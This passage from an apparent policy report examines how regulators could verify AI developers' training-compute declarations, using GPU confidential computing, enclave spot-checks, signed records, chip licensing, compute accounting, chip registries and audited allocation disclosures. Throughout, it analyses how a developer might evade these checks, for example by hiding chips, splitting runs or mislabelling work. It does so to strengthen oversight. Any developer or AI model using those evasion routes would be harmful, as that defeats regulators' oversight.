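By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had trained models in confidential mode on eight B200 GPUs, with encryption on the NVLink connections between them. Ansari's April 2026 statement that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs using several GPUs was therefore out of date for the newest chips, though it remains a fair warning about older ones. He took it from an earlier proposal for hardware guarantees, which added that NVIDIA had suggested such support for its next generation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training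 in confidential mode adds substantial overhead on the H100, and that the V100 and A100 have no trusted execution environment (TEE).

Asad and Grunseid ran each job twice on the same computer, once with confidential mode and once without:

| Model | Normal step | Confidential step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
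| About 43 billion parameters, only some used for each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The arithmetic was as fast as before. The extra time went on encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange. Running finished models was only 1 to 3% slower with well-adapted software, but 30 to 40% slower with some standard configurations.

A slowdown of 13% would stretch the 30-day run at Site A to about 34 days, which a developer might accept. But Site A has 512 computers with eight GPUs each, and the benchmark covers only one such computer. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between computers or the time attestation takes, and they did not test whether the protection withstands attack.

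The slowdown could be much larger for traffic between computers. GPUs in a cluster normally exchange data directly with the network, but confidential mode blocks this. The data must pass through the CPU at each end, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Suppose the developer divides the Site A model among the eight GPUs in each computer and runs 512 copies. Each GPU must then combine 17.5 gigabytes of gradients with those of its counterparts in the other copies. The usual method sends about twice that amount, so communication would take at least 3.5 seconds per step, whereas a whole step now takes about one second.

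The developer could reduce this traffic by dividing each copy of the model among more computers. A forthcoming standard, TDISP, would also let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested does not yet support it. Even if speed were no obstacle, the verifier would have to check 4,096 GPU reports and 512 CPU reports, and the training software would have to record which machines worked together on the run.

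### A CPU enclave that checks ordinary GPUs

Most existing GPUs cannot attest a training run, but many servers have a CPU with a trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave. Two recent systems leave the heavy computation on ordinary GPUs and use the enclave to check samples of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, AFTune, which is designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model.

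AFTune divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few steps. While the GPUs work, the provider stores the values that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. It must send them before it learns which blocks the customer will check. The customer then picks blocks at random, and an enclave repeats the calculation for those blocks.

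This recording slowed training by 11 to 28% for a model with 14 billion parameters, depending on the size of the blocks, and by 18 to 36% for one with 8 billion. The larger model needed 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples, and the enclave took between 30 seconds and two minutes to check a block.

If k blocks are false and the customer checks a fraction π of all blocks, the chance of finding at least one false block is approximately

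1 − (1 − π)^k.

A provider that skips a quarter of the steps falsifies many blocks, and Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would expose it 87% of the time. Tampering with a tenth of the parameters in a single step affects very few blocks, so checking even half of all blocks would catch the provider only 50 to 75% of the time.

AFTune protects a customer from a provider that does less work than it promised. A regulator worries about a developer that does more work than it declares, which is harder to detect. If the developer cut 20 trillion tokens from the middle of the record, only the blocks at the cut would be false, as with a transcript. With 80 layers in blocks of four, there would be 20 false blocks, and a 5% sample of all blocks would include at least one of them 64% of the time. But checking that sample would mean repeating 2.1×10^23 FLOP on CPUs, which are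 far slower than the GPUs that did the original work.

Storage is an even bigger problem. If the Site A model represents each token with 8,192 numbers in every layer, the values at the edges of the blocks would take up about 690 kilobytes per token, or 6.9 exabytes for the whole run. That is roughly 4,000 times the size of the checkpoints in a training transcript. The developer could store less and regenerate the missing values on request, but only if its GPUs reproduced them exactly. AFTune therefore looks practical for fine-tuning, but much less so for the original training.

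Ge and colleagues use the enclave more actively, to verify that a developer has added the noise required for differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The GPUs calculate the gradients, while the enclave holds the model, applies every update and repeats a random sample of the GPU work to check it. The checks made private training take 4.4 to 14.9% longer than on GPUs alone. Training entirely inside the CPU enclave took eight to nine times as long.

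This design would suit a compute declaration better, because an enclave that applies every update could also count the updates. The developer could not cut steps out of the record later. But the whole model's gradients would still have to move into the enclave at every step, which at Site A would mean 140 gigabytes every second.

### TRACE, a record signed inside a TEE

TRACE is an open format for statements that software produces inside a TEE. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and in August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of the format. TRACE uses the attester, verifier and relying-party roles of the standard architecture (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). It is intended mainly for AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by using other software.

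The example record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) describes an agent that processes payments. Its main fields are:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of TEE and hash of the loaded software |
| Policy | Hash of the rules in force, and whether the system enforces them |
| Data class | The label "confidential" |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the transcript and the number of tool calls, three in this case |
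| Appraisal | The verifier's verdict and address |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public log |
| Key | A public key |

The record includes its time of issue but has no field for training tokens or compute. TRACE builds on the general standard for attestation tokens, which defines no claims specific to AI. A draft submitted to the IETF proposes such claims for weights, training data and permitted uses.

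A field for training compute would be easy to add, but the signature's guarantee would depend on how the software filled it in. The signed total can be trusted if the program counts tokens as it processes them. If the program instead copies the total from a settings file, the developer can put any figure there and the signature will still be valid. The "confidential" label in the example has the same weakness if an operator supplies it. A regulator would therefore have to approve the program as well as the format of the record.

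### Stolen device keys

All these statements depend on the device's secret key staying inside the device. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from machines they had physical access to. A stolen key produces the same signatures as the real device, so a verifier cannot detect the theft from a report. Intel and AMD have responded that their TEEs are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that OPAQUE refers users to the research and does not claim to have solved the problem.

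The chip makers' answer is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears remote intruders and trusts the provider to guard the building. It is less helpful for compute declarations, because the developer may own both the building and the machines. The manufacturer can revoke a key once it learns the key was stolen, but a developer that had extracted a key from its own chip would not report doing so. Device signatures are therefore more convincing when someone other than the developer controls access to the hardware.

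### Chips that need signed permission

Signatures can also work in the opposite direction, so that a chip or cluster runs only after someone else has signed. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest applies this idea to finished models. The model's owner distributes encrypted weights, and a computer that is to run them requests a nonce from a key service. The computer returns attestation reports that include the nonce and a hash of its software. The service checks the reports and, if they meet the owner's conditions, releases the decryption key to that software alone.

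OPAQUE has tried this exchange on an H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. Help Net Security cautions that the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs, so passing it does not show that a particular machine is secure.

This method works only when the computer needs a secret that someone else holds. A developer training a new model from random initial weights needs no such secret, so a regulator that wanted to control training would have to build the restriction into the chip. Ansari describes several proposals for this. The most detailed, by Petrie, places about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each controlling some essential function. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use at most about 0.5% as many transistors as the 80 billion in an H100.

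Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew it, the circuit generates a nonce and the regulator signs a licence for that nonce, so the developer cannot reuse an old licence. If the allowance runs out, the circuit stops and the chip no longer works properly. The circuits store only the regulator's verification key, which is public, so extracting it would not help anyone forge a licence.

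In a milder proposal from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a current licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, under the name Intel On Demand.

Licences that expire after a fixed time can limit training compute without counting operations. If the regulator licensed Site A's 4,096 chips for 28 days, the chips could perform at most 9.8×10^24 FLOP at the peak speed used earlier, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. (An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the licence would have to be shorter if the developer used 8-bit training.) But the licence would also cover failed runs and the everyday use of finished models. A data centre that served customers all year would need constant renewals, and it could use the compute from each renewal for training too.

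Some proposals would require several parties to approve a large run. In one version, a chip would accept a licence only if all or most of a group of governments had signed it. With a threshold signature, the chip could check this using a single verification key. If any three of five governments could issue a licence, three would have to refuse before the chips stopped. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop every chip covered by the scheme.

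Ansari considers this kind of approval speculative and knows of no prototype. The designers would have to decide who holds the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what happens when one of them does not reply. He thinks licences in general are closer to reality because they could build on the secure start-up and attestation that data-centre GPUs already have. But he cites researchers who call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and he expects many states to reject a system that lets another country disable their chips.

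Chips already sold, such as the H100s at Site A, have none of Petrie's circuits, and no later update could add them. Licensing would therefore have little effect on training until developers had replaced most of their existing chips. Until then, the old chips would be the most useful for a hidden run because they need no permission.

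## Signed usage records that must add up to a cluster's capacity

A developer may also want to show that it carried out no hidden training run, on old chips or new ones. There are no weights, dataset or log for the claim "we trained nothing above 10^25 FLOP", so the developer has nothing to hash or prove step by step. But a chip can do only a limited amount of work in a month, so if the developer can account for all of that work, it can show that no capacity was left for a hidden run.

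Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this method compute accounting. Each job on a cluster produces a signed certificate of the compute it used, and idle chips produce certificates too. The certificates must add up to what the cluster could have done. If the capacity is K and the certified amounts are u₁ to uₙ, the compute left for hidden work is

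R = K − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ).

The developer's claim holds for the month if R is below the threshold, every certified job is below it, and no two jobs were secretly parts of one run. Over several months, the regulator has to add up the values of R, because a hidden run could continue from one month to the next.

This would have exposed the failed run in May, which the Site A declaration left out. The site's 4,096 chips were available for 3,047,424 GPU-hours that month, and the developer would have had to account for all of them, for example like this:

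| Use of Site A in May | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Failed training run, 10 days | 983,040 |
| Answering customers' requests, 15 days | 1,474,560 |
| Idle, 6 days | 589,824 |
| Total | 3,047,424 |

Without the first line, almost a third of the month would be missing. The developer could still argue that the Commission's rules exempt the run, but it could not conceal the run. The property at stake is coverage, which means the declarations together leave out no run and no compute.

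Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the whole task into four checks. The examples from Site A show why a regulator needs all of them:

| Check | A violation it should catch |
|---|---|
| Declared jobs ran as described | The developer trains on 30 trillion tokens and declares 10 trillion |
| Declared jobs obey the rules | The developer truthfully declares a run above its limit |
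| Known data centres ran nothing else | The developer leaves out the run in May |
| There are no hidden data centres | The developer trains on chips that the regulator doesn't know about |

Compute accounting performs the third check. It depends on the first check, because a false certificate could fill a gap in the account, and on the fourth, because K includes only known chips. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheating developer will pick the check it is most likely to pass, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check. They also suggest a margin, such as halving the separate checks' thresholds, because a small hidden run and a small false declaration could add up to a large violation.

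They describe six largely independent ways, or layers, of carrying out the four checks. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, one tapping the network between chips and the other using sensors to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

### What the guarantee processor signs

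The most detailed design for the certificates is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant enclosure that holds one or more AI chips and a small second processor, the guarantee processor. In their preferred version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor controls. The guarantee processor signs with its own key, much as a chip signs an attestation report. The guarantee processor's design would be open source, so parties who don't trust the maker of the AI chip could still inspect the part that signs.

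The guarantee processors issue receipts and can combine them into simpler ones. The first receipts might list how many FLOP each of Site A's chips contributed to the model. The next would give only the total, 4.2×10^24 FLOP, and the last would record only that the total was below 10^25 FLOP. The developer could show the regulator this last receipt and keep the others private.

To produce a correct total, the processors need to know which chips contributed to which results. Petrie and Aarne propose a log that travels with the data:

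1. The operator switches every chip off and on again, which erases any stored data.
2. Each interlock gives its chip a new session number and sets the chip's FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever a chip sends data, its interlock attaches a log of all the chips that could have influenced the data, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

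Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents the same work from being counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. If each message carried only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so the total is 3,000.

Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so the log for Site A would take up only 115 kilobytes. A log for a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes, still small next to the gigabytes of data that chips exchange in training.

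The log counts every operation that could have influenced the model, so it gives an upper bound on training compute. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold needs such a bound, and a proof of training cannot provide one. The bound can be too high. For example, if a chip served customers for two weeks before joining the training run, those operations would also count unless the operator restarted the chip first.

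It can also be too low, because a chip that never sends anything never appears in another chip's log. Petrie and Aarne cite failed attempts at generating synthetic training data as an example. The Commission counts discarded samples, but chips that produced only discarded samples would be missing from the log. Compute accounting would include those chips, because it requires a record of their hours too.

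### Data that arrives without a log

Training data and users' requests come from outside the system, with no record of the compute used to produce them. A developer could exploit this gap to hide compute it has already used. In the split run described earlier, the developer could copy the halfway weights to an ordinary disk, restart the chips, and load the weights again as if they were data. The log for the second half would then start from zero.

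In the FlexHEG design, the interlock records the hash and size of everything that comes in. Small amounts can pass without explanation, but they add up in the log, and 140 gigabytes of weights would stand out. For larger amounts, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect the data and sign its hash, or the system could accept only data whose hash was recorded long enough ago, for example on a public blockchain. If chips stopped every run at 10^26 FLOP and outside data had to be three months old, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

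The delay looks like the more dependable safeguard against reloaded weights, because a computer can check a date. It does little against text written by a secretly trained model, since the developer can generate the text and then wait. For text, the regulator depends on the auditor, who has to decide from samples whether people wrote it.

Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer could also get around a limit on single models by training several models separately, each for a different kind of question, and combining them into one product that passes each question to the right model. Three such models at 4.2×10^24 FLOP each would total 1.26×10^25 FLOP, but every certificate would show a figure below the EU's threshold. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to be weaker than one large model. They suggest that developers report basic facts about each run so that regulators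 can look for groups of similar runs.

### How to tell training from other work

The records can also add up to the cluster's capacity if the developer mislabels a job. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who trains on a whole data centre but claims that 80% of the compute was used for inference. At Site A, this would reduce the declared training compute to 8.4×10^23 FLOP, with every GPU-hour still accounted for. They discuss four ways to check what kind of job was run.

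The simplest approach is to keep detailed records for an auditor. These resemble a training transcript, but the hardware takes memory snapshots at random moments and stores their hashes, so the developer cannot alter the snapshots later. This approach requires little new technology, but it takes a lot of skilled engineers' time and reveals trade secrets.

Software could instead classify jobs from power consumption, memory use and the pattern of communication between chips. The developer would not have to change anything. But the software would sometimes raise false alarms, and a determined developer could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers still need to assemble a dataset of permitted and forbidden jobs before they can develop such classifiers.

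In the third approach, the developer declares each mathematical operation, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to check the results. Petrie and Aarne think it would be useful for the processor to be able to check one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. They estimate the list of operations would grow by about ten kilobytes per second for each chip. For Site A in June, that comes to 106 terabytes, less than a tenth of the storage needed for the checkpoints in a training transcript.

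Finally, the chips could accept work only through approved software with a limited set of functions. Some forbidden jobs would then be impossible to write, but developers would have to adapt their code to the software's limits.

Declaring the operations seems to suit compute accounting best. The certificate would be based on work that the guarantee processor had partly repeated, so the developer could not simply relabel a training run as inference.

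### GPU-hours or FLOP

The certificates could give amounts in FLOP or in GPU-hours, which are easier to add up. Site A's capacity in June was 2,949,120 GPU-hours, and since the declared run occupied every chip for the whole month, the account balances exactly. But the declared 4.2×10^24 FLOP is based on 40% utilisation. At full speed, the same GPU-hours would yield 1.05×10^25 FLOP, so a balanced account could in theory understate the compute by a factor of up to 2.5. Training with 8-bit numbers would double this limit.

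An account in FLOP has the opposite problem, because subtracting the declared run leaves 6.3×10^24 FLOP unexplained, 1.5 times as much as the run itself. Most of this is probably unused capacity, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. To tell unused capacity from hidden work, the regulator needs an independent estimate of how fast the job should have run. If a well-run job of this kind reached 45% of the cluster's capacity, the unexplained part would shrink to about 5×10^23 FLOP. Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the open research problems.

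Even a rough estimate would expose some large lies. In an earlier example, Site A had 12,288 chips, and the developer trained on 30 trillion tokens but declared 10 trillion. If the declared 4.2×10^24 FLOP had taken all 8.8 million GPU-hours, utilisation would have been only 13%. The developer would have to explain why its chips were so slow, or invent other jobs to fill the time.

The developer might say that the chips did some of the work twice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP may have involved 1.5×10^25. At Site A, repeating the whole forward pass would take eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, or 5.6×10^24 FLOP in total. If the regulator accepted this explanation without checking, the developer could use the extra 1.4×10^24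 FLOP each month for something else and complete a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in just over seven months. The paper still rates compute accounting as moderately feasible, with less than a year of preparation.

Even if the regulator could resolve all this and measure GPU-hours to within 5%, the error at Site A would be 147,456 GPU-hours a month, enough for about 2.1×10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Hiding a run of 10^25 FLOP within that error would take about 48 months, and the model would probably be long out of date by then. But a company with 48 clusters of this size, or about 197,000 chips, could hide the same run in a single month. A regulator should therefore set the permitted error as a fixed amount of compute for each company, not as a percentage.

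Baker and colleagues concede that monitoring from outside the chip works only for agreements that can tolerate significant error. They add that this tolerance will shrink as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute.

### Which parts exist

Most of the system was still on paper in 2025. Petrie and colleagues call their own descriptions rough sketches and are not sure that all of them would work. Taken together with the accounts by Petrie and Aarne and by Baker and colleagues, they give the following picture:

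| Part | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Device that monitors a chip's power use | Prototype |
| Signed record of how a model was trained | Limited open-source version |
| Interlock on the chip's data path | Design, possibly adaptable from existing network cards |
| FLOP log shared between chips | Design |
| Certificates that the operator can't delete or withhold | Outline |
| Automatic classification of jobs | Idea, with no dataset for testing |
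| Enclosure that responds to tampering | On sale for small security processors, not yet adapted to AI chips |

The log depends on the interlock having a count of the operations its chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock could read the chip's performance counters, scan the code the chip runs, or estimate the count from power use. The first two methods require some trust in the chip, and the third is imprecise.

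The enclosure is hard to build because an AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape without leaving an opening for an intruder's tools. Petrie and Aarne think national governments could probably break into the best current enclosures. But for accounting, the enclosure only has to show afterwards that someone opened it. An intruder would have to tamper with many enclosures to hide a large run, so inspectors could check a random sample.

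Chips with built-in guarantee processors, like those with built-in licensing, would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development, so they favour parts that could be added to existing chips, such as a modified network card. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, which is very little for a project of this kind.

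### Where the number of chips comes from

The capacity K is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the month and, for an account in FLOP, by the speed of each chip. Signatures can confirm that 4,096 genuine chips reported from Site A, but they cannot show that the developer owns no others. With another 8,192 chips in an unregistered building, the developer could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 36 days at 40% utilisation, and the account for Site A would still balance.

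The number of chips therefore has to come from other evidence. Production records are the most promising source, because few companies can make AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. There are also comparatively few chips to track. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

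*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty built around such an inventory. The treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, so the Site A run would be illegal. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) could operate only in monitored facilities.

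Once a registry exists, inspectors can check it by sampling. Baker and colleagues propose following random chips from manufacture to destruction. If 5% of the chips registered at Site A had gone elsewhere, an inspector who asked to see 60 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Signal-delay checks could confirm where other chips are without a visit. Petrie and colleagues add that an operator could show that all the chips it bought for a data centre are connected to the same network. Because all these checks start from a list, they can reveal that a registered chip is missing but not that someone owns an unlisted one.

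Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how eight proposals for international agreements deal with this. They distinguish three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, though two have no measures for finding hidden chips. They conclude that the first two tasks remain feasible even if dangerous models come to need much less compute, but that finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable as the facilities get smaller.

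The figures they cite from the research organisation Epoch AI show the size of the gap. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest were attributable to China, and another 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch located only 15% of the worldwide total in identified facilities, but it used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so a government with access to sales records and the power to inspect buildings should find many more.

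Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At that ratio, the 8,192 hidden chips would draw about 8 megawatts, so satellites might miss them. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, but that search would have to find chips already in data centres this small.

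Koopmanschap and Barten's favourable verdict on the other two tasks covers only technical feasibility, and it relies on being able to shut down a facility completely or stop chip production if monitoring fails. An emergency treaty might allow those measures, but a regulator enforcing a reporting duty such as the EU's could hardly use them to settle a doubtful account.

### Training spread over many sites

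Hidden chips can be spread across many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate the hardware cost of training a model across sites that are each too small to require registration under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The hardware would cost $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Training this way is inefficient, so the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

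Rahman concludes that developers could evade existing and proposed compute thresholds in this way, and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protections, and registration rules based on a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. The estimates extrapolate from published experiments to larger runs, so the exact costs are uncertain. But many companies could afford the estimated $31 million for a run at the EU's threshold, and it would remain affordable even at several times that cost.

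Compute accounting can still work when the chips are spread out, because a chip in a small office has as many hours to account for as one at Site A. The weakness is the exemption for small clusters, which allows a developer to leave chips out of K by dividing them into groups of 16. A regulator could close this gap by applying the limit to the total number of chips each owner holds across all sites. The developer would then also have to divide the chips among front companies, which would leave the contracts and payments that a forensic accountant looks for.

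## Compute disclosures checked and signed by human auditors

Most of the hardware for automatic compute accounting does not exist yet. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A less drastic option is to keep the data centres running and have human auditors check what companies use them for. The auditors read company records, question staff, and sign a statement of their professional judgement.

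The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a proposal of this kind in November 2026. The group wants AI companies to "pace" themselves, that is, to delay when AI systems reach a given level of capability. As a first step, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that each company regularly report how it divides its compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that a third-party auditor verify the report. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out the details.

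The Site A declaration covers one training run, whereas these disclosures would cover everything a company does with its chips. Lifland argues that delaying large runs isn't enough, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. Once allowed to train again, the company could use all those improvements at once and make a sudden leap.

### From a log to published percentages

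The company first logs every workload. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time, plus details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Employee responsible | Code and datasets, links to the jobs and AI agents it started, link to any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the results feed into training |
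| Running models internally | Access key | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the results feed into training, links to any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Employee responsible | Model, tokens, transcript, link to the work it monitors |

AI agents can launch research jobs themselves, so an auditor may need the links to trace an experiment back through several agents. The transcripts are incomplete because some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their data. For those customers' work, an auditor can see how many tokens the model processed but not what they were about.

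The company then adds up the GPU-hours, converting different chips to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. The result depends on how it compares the chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast. If a company trains on 1,000 H100s and serves customers on 1,000 H200s, customers get 50% of its compute measured by peak speed, but 59% measured by memory speed. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

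Next, the company sorts the work into capabilities and everything else, partly with an AI classifier and partly by hand. Capabilities work includes training more capable models, experimenting to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and running models internally to support any of these. Work that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities.

The company also estimates its idle compute, which consists of spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. This category is easy to abuse because an idle chip and a chip running an unlogged job both leave no entries in the log. An auditor would need separate evidence, such as power consumption, to tell them apart.

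On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the same proposal with a new introduction, compare an example company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
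| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows both count towards capabilities, whose share falls from 66% to 20%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

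If Site A were the developer's only data centre, its May disclosures would show 32% of compute going to capabilities, all of it on the failed run. This method counts that run, unlike the European Commission's rules. The share would be 100% in June, and under a 15% cap that month's run would have taken 200 days instead of 30.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used.

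### How wrong the figures could be

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. Lifland distinguishes two things an auditor has to establish: that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company says, and that the company used no other compute. A false log entry or a wrong classification would defeat the first check, and unregistered chips would defeat the second.

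The compute behind training data that a company gets from outside is harder to classify. If the company buys data generated by another company's model, the compute would appear in the other company's records. If it trains on its own customers' conversations, the compute would appear under "serving customers". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from August 2026, suggests that companies agree to avoid both practices.

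Dean and Larsen also worry that executives could lie, or that employees could conspire without telling them. A company could also mislead without an outright lie, by stretching its categories until the percentages look right. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company has not used outside compute or misclassified capabilities work. An executive who stretched the categories would then have to sign a false statement.

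Dean and Larsen argue that further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. They estimated this figure rather than measuring it in a trial, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The group's August paper describes some measures that stricter auditing might involve, including giving auditors as much internal access as privileged employees, interviewing whistleblowers and imposing harsh penalties.

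Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error means six percentage points of all the company's compute, a developer under a 15% cap could be using 21%. The Site A run would then take 143 days instead of 200, still a considerable slowdown. But, as with compute accounting, the same percentage error can hide more compute at a larger company. With a million H100s at 40% utilisation, 6% of the chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about five days, so the method could support a cap on overall research effort but not a threshold for single runs.

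### Why a signing policy cannot check purpose

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chips for ten days to train a model to find security flaws in software. Its safety team might want the model to check the company's own systems, or its product team might want to sell a better programming assistant. The code, data, GPU-hours and finished weights could be identical in both cases, so a policy checker would return the same answer. Adding a field for the purpose would not help, since the developer could enter either one.

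The purpose can also change after the signature. A company might train the model for its safety team in June and put it into a product in December. Dean and Larsen avoid part of this problem by classifying work according to its effects on capabilities. The auditor then has to predict what a piece of research will lead to, instead of guessing the company's motives.

They concede that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use work labelled "non-capabilities" to advance capabilities substantially. That seems too relaxed, because checking this condition requires someone to judge how much each project advances capabilities, which is the judgement the definition was supposed to guide.

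The published sample of projects would help only if readers could recognise a mislabelled one. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category was actually used for capabilities, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. But if readers recognised only one in four mislabelled projects from the company's description, the chance of catching any would fall to 53%.

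The August paper predicts that regulators will find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most research mixes the two. It proposes the cleverer solution of requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay for the compute and give the benefits to its competitors.

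A computer could check compliance with much of this rule, for instance by looking for the hash of each project's results in a public log. But companies would keep their best production code out of experiments they had to publish, which might make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with 5% of compute, a share small enough to tolerate even if all of it were used to advance capabilities, and raising the share to perhaps 25% once the system works.

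### What an auditor's key can enforce

Although no key can establish the purpose of the work, a regulator could accept a disclosure only if it met conditions such as these:

1. The company and an accredited auditor have both signed it.
2. Every field has a value.
3. The GPU-hours in all categories add up to the capacity of the company's registered chips.
4. The reporting period begins when the previous one ended.
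5. The share for capabilities is below the cap.

The third condition should use GPU-hours because rounded percentages may not add up to 100%. Site A's figures for May round to 32%, 48% and 19%, which total 99%, so software that required exactly 100% would reject an honest disclosure. The fourth condition prevents a company from leaving out a busy fortnight. All five conditions are public rules, so ordinary certificates would be enough.

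The company could also commit to its complete log before anyone drew the random sample of 30 projects, so it could not replace an awkward project with a harmless one.

A company that relabelled a tenth of its capabilities research as safety research would still meet every condition if its auditor missed the change or ignored it. The value of the second signature therefore depends on the auditor's competence and independence, and on what the auditor stands to lose.

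### Who may act as an auditor

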